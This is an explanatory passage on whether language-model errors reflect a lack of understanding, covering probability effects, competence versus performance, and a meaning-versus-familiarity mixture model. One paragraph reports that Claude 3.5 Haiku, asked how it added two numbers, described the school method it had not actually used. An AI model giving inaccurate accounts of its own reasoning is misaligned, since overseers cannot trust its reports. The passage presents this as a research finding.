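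As expected, the probability of the input had smaller and less consistent effects than the probability of the correct answer, except when the model had to recall a fact. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. These results suggest that when a question has a systematic solution, an unusual phrase such as "on Chinese soil" may matter less than how familiar the correct answer is.

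Wording affected accuracy even when the calculation stayed the same. Both models were better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. They also improved, though less, when the prompt began with an uninformative sentence saying only that they must return an answer based on an input. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits and 17% of the time when they were written as words with alternating capitals, like "tWo HuNdReD".

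In a 2024 follow-up, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text.

### Do errors show a lack of understanding?

People who understand English sometimes give different answers to paraphrases of the same question, as the "forbid" and Moses questions show. So when a model does this, it doesn't prove that the model lacks understanding.

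Linguists have long distinguished an ability from its use on a particular occasion, which Chomsky (1965) called competence and performance. A fluent speaker who is tired or distracted may misunderstand a sentence without losing the ability to understand it. Likewise, a model might be able to parse a question and still answer wrongly because a familiar answer was more probable.

If we treat every wrong answer as a slip, no result could count against the claim that the model has the ability. Anyone who blames an obstacle should therefore remove it and check whether the model then succeeds. Malek and colleagues did this by rewriting easy versions of famous puzzles with unfamiliar stories. The models improved, so familiarity had prevented them from using an ability they had.

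The mention of Celsius may have helped GPT-4 either use a general ability to calculate or recall memorised pairs of temperatures. McCoy and colleagues tried to rule out recall by using only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of ten. That eliminated 99.8% of the temperature pairs in a sample of web text, but the models had trained on so much text that they could still have seen some of the rest.

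A critic can reply that using an ability reliably is part of having it. A tourist who can order coffee only with the exact sentence in a phrasebook doesn't speak the language. Similarly, someone who knows how to shift letters and can decode shifts of 1 and 3 should also manage a shift of 2. GPT-4 almost never did, so it had only the much narrower ability to decode a few common ciphers.

This reply is convincing, but it doesn't settle how much reliability is enough. A court interpreter needs more than a tourist does. The conditions under which errors occur also matter, because people usually judge an ability by how well it works in ordinary circumstances. Frequent errors on ordinary paraphrases count heavily against a claim of understanding, since understanding a language largely consists of coping with the many ways people say the same thing. A rare error on an odd prompt, such as one in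 alternating capitals, counts for very little because readers seldom meet such text.

A model may also use more than one route to an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the approximate size of the sum and another that used a memorised fact, that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to one ending in 5. Together the paths gave 95, without the model recalling the whole sum or using the method children learn at school. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method, so a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of its route. The models that compared rivers also seem to have combined routes, since both their own figures and the order of the names influenced their choices.

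A simple way to describe such a mixture is

$$p(a \mid q) = \lambda\, p_{\text{meaning}}(a \mid q) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{familiar}}(a \mid q)$$

where $p_{\text{meaning}}$ is how likely answer $a$ would be if the model relied only on the meaning of question $q$, $p_{\text{familiar}}$ is how likely it would be if the model relied only on familiar text, and $\lambda$ is the weight of meaning, from 0 to 1. Imagine one model with a weight of 0.9 and another with 0.3. Asked whether a kilogram of steel is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, both say that they weigh the same, because meaning and familiarity agree. With two kilograms of feathers, the first model is right 90% of the time and the second 30%.

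The weight probably varies with the question. This idea can be tested only by predicting the weight from something measured beforehand, such as how often the question's wording appears in training text. Testing whether popularity explains the mammoth answers also requires a measurement made beforehand.
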